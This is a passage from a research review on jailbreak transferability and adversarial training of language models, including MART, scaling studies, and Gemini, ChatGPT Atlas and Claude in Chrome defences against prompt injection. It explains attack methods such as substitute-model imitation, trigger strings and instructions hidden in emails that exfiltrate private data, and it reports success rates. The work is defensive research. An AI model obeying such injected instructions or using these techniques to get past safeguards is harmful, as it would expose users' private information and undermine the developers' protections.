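They then asked how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another. Their score is the probability that a random prompt that works on the target was stronger on the source than a random prompt that fails, so chance gives 0.5. No pair of very similar models had a low score, though some dissimilar pairs had high ones. Similarity and score were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. The score only measures whether the same prompts tend to work on both models, so it can be high even if the target is far more resistant overall.

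A second experiment deliberately changed the similarity by training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests, much as Papernot and colleagues' attacker trained a substitute for a hosted image classifier. In one of three pairs, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, so the average prompt shared about 59 of its 100 nearest neighbours between the two models, up from about 44. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model then worked better on the model it had imitated, and so did new attacks computed on the imitating model. This is better evidence than the correlation, but imitation changes more than the measured similarity, and the gains in transfer didn't closely follow the gains in similarity during training.

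Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit representations that models share, not just gaps in safety training. Their explanation resembles the shared-features account of transfer between image classifiers. It also suggests that a model's predecessor could be a useful source of attacks for adversarial training, since successive models from one developer probably have similar representations.

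### Repeated attacks on the model in training

In most published work on repeated attack and training, researchers attack the current model, train it on the results and attack it again, without using a separate predecessor. This is closer to Mądry and colleagues' method than to a cascade.

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) trains two copies of a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, one as attacker and one as target. In each round, the attacker writes new prompts similar to those that worked before, and the target answers them. *MART* then trains the attacker on the prompts that succeeded, and the target on its own answers that scored well for both safety and helpfulness. The table shows how often the target gave unsafe answers, according to an automatic safety score.

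| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of adversarial prompts | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| New prompts from the attacker | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

By round 2, the rate on the fixed prompts had fallen by two-thirds, but the attacker's new prompts worked slightly better than in round 1. The rate on new prompts fell later, either because the target had become safer or because the attacker was no longer producing new kinds of attacks. Ge and colleagues stopped after round 4, when too few attacks succeeded to provide enough training data.

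The safety score was also used to select the training answers, so it probably overstates the improvement. The score fell by 84.7% on the fixed prompts, while human reviewers found a smaller drop in unsafe answers, from 17.2% to 8.0%.

Ge and colleagues also tried triggers made on four fixed models from the LLaMA and Guanaco families, a setup that resembles ensemble adversarial training. These triggers were among the most effective attacks in round 1 but lost much of their effect once the target had trained on them, and the training only modestly improved safety on ordinary adversarial prompts. These results don't necessarily count against fixed sources, because the type of attack could explain the difference. The triggers were odd strings at the end of a request, whereas the attacker model wrote natural sentences.

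In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) mainly studied language models fine-tuned as classifiers, for example to detect spam, so each input had a correct label, as in the image experiments. Each round, they computed 200 new attacks on the current model, added them to a pool with all the earlier ones, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and clean examples. On several tasks, the success rate of new attacks of the type used in training fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, and below 5% after more rounds.

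Adversarially trained language models were less robust when the attack changed. Training on triggers at the end of a text protected larger models well against triggers placed 90% of the way through, but protected smaller models less. No model was reliably protected against triggers at the start.

Howe and colleagues also asked who gains when both sides spend more. For a fixed success rate, the computation A that an attacker needs grew with the defender's training computation D roughly as

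$$A\propto D^{s},\qquad s<1.$$

If s were 0.5, a defender who doubled their spending would force the attacker to spend only 41% more. Attackers had this advantage at every model size tested. It shrank as models grew, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues.

### From Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 2.5

The closest published case to a predecessor training its successor comes from Google DeepMind. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions hidden in an email or calendar entry could make Gemini send a user's private information to an attacker. The version of Gemini 2.0 they tested had no defences against this attack.

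To train Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind's researchers used several automated attacks to find malicious instructions that worked, then had a language model expand these into many thousands of examples. They paired successful attacks with answers in which the model carried out the user's request and ignored the attacker's. They say the natural approach is to train a new version on attacks that worked against previous versions, but they don't specify which version each training attack had fooled.

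Attacks optimised on Gemini 2.0 and placed in 1,799 prompts succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. None of the five tools in this test had appeared in the adversarial training, so Gemini 2.5 hadn't simply memorised the situations. Shi and colleagues then ran the attacks again from scratch on Gemini 2.5. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for attacks made and tested on Gemini 2.0, and the second is for attacks made and tested on Gemini 2.5.

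| Task | TAP (natural language) | Actor-critic (natural language) | Beam search (random tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, used in training | 99.8% → 53.6% | 66.2% → 40.8% | 74.8% → 4.2% |
| Calendar, not used in training | 100% → 94.6% | 96.8% → 59.6% | 98.6% → 0% |

The average drop is 47 points, but an attacker would choose the most effective method, and on the calendar task that method still worked almost every time. Shi and colleagues say that without the fresh attacks they would have overestimated the new model's robustness. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of the training attacks, because the two models differ in many other ways. For example, Gemini 2.5 is more capable, which Shi and colleagues think made it easier to attack with natural language.

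Adding a warning to the prompt that told the model not to reveal private information cut the figure from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning alone gave 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so it accounted for most of the protection.

### Developers' accounts since then

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a faster cycle for its browser agent, a model that reads and acts on web pages. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to find attacks on the agent. This attacker can try an attack in simulation, read the agent's reasoning and revise the attack. OpenAI then trains updated agents against the attacker, concentrating on attacks that succeed against the agent currently in use. It had already released one such update by publication, but it gives no success rates for the old or new agent.

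Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes something closer to sequential adversarial training. When an attack succeeds against a current Claude model, Anthropic adds it to a library used to train future models. The current model has already been trained against prompt injection, so some of the attacks used to train its successor are ones that succeeded against a defended model. The library also includes attacks from outside testers and real-world monitoring, so it isn't limited to automated attacks on the current model.

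Anthropic reports that, without additional safeguards, professional testers' attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against the later Opus 5. It doesn't say whether the testers adapted their attacks to Opus 5. If they didn't, the fall may be more like Gemini's drop from 92% to 18% than like Gemini's results against fresh attacks. Better attacks can also show that an old model is less robust than earlier tests suggested. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a success rate of about 1% in its browser tests of Opus 4.5, even with 100 attempts per scenario. The later test, which used stronger attacks and different settings, found a rate of 16.7% even with the safeguards available in November.

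Independent tests show that newer models aren't always more robust. In Gray Swan's test with 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes rates of 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Neither comparison separates the effect of training on a predecessor's attacks from the effects of other changes between releases.

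### Defended and undefended sources

None of these studies compares otherwise identical language models trained on attacks from defended and undefended sources, and neither does the Gemini work. If Gemini's training attacks came from the undefended Gemini 2.0, the method was closer to ensemble adversarial training with a single source than to a cascade.

Shi and colleagues added eight defences to Gemini 2.0, one at a time, and ran three attacks against each. They made attacks with and without the defence in place, then tested both sets on the defended system. In 8 of the 24 cases, the attacks made without the defence worked better. Shi and colleagues suspect an effect like gradient masking. A defended language model could therefore be a poor source of training attacks if the search for attacks on it fails, but they didn't train a model on either set to test this.
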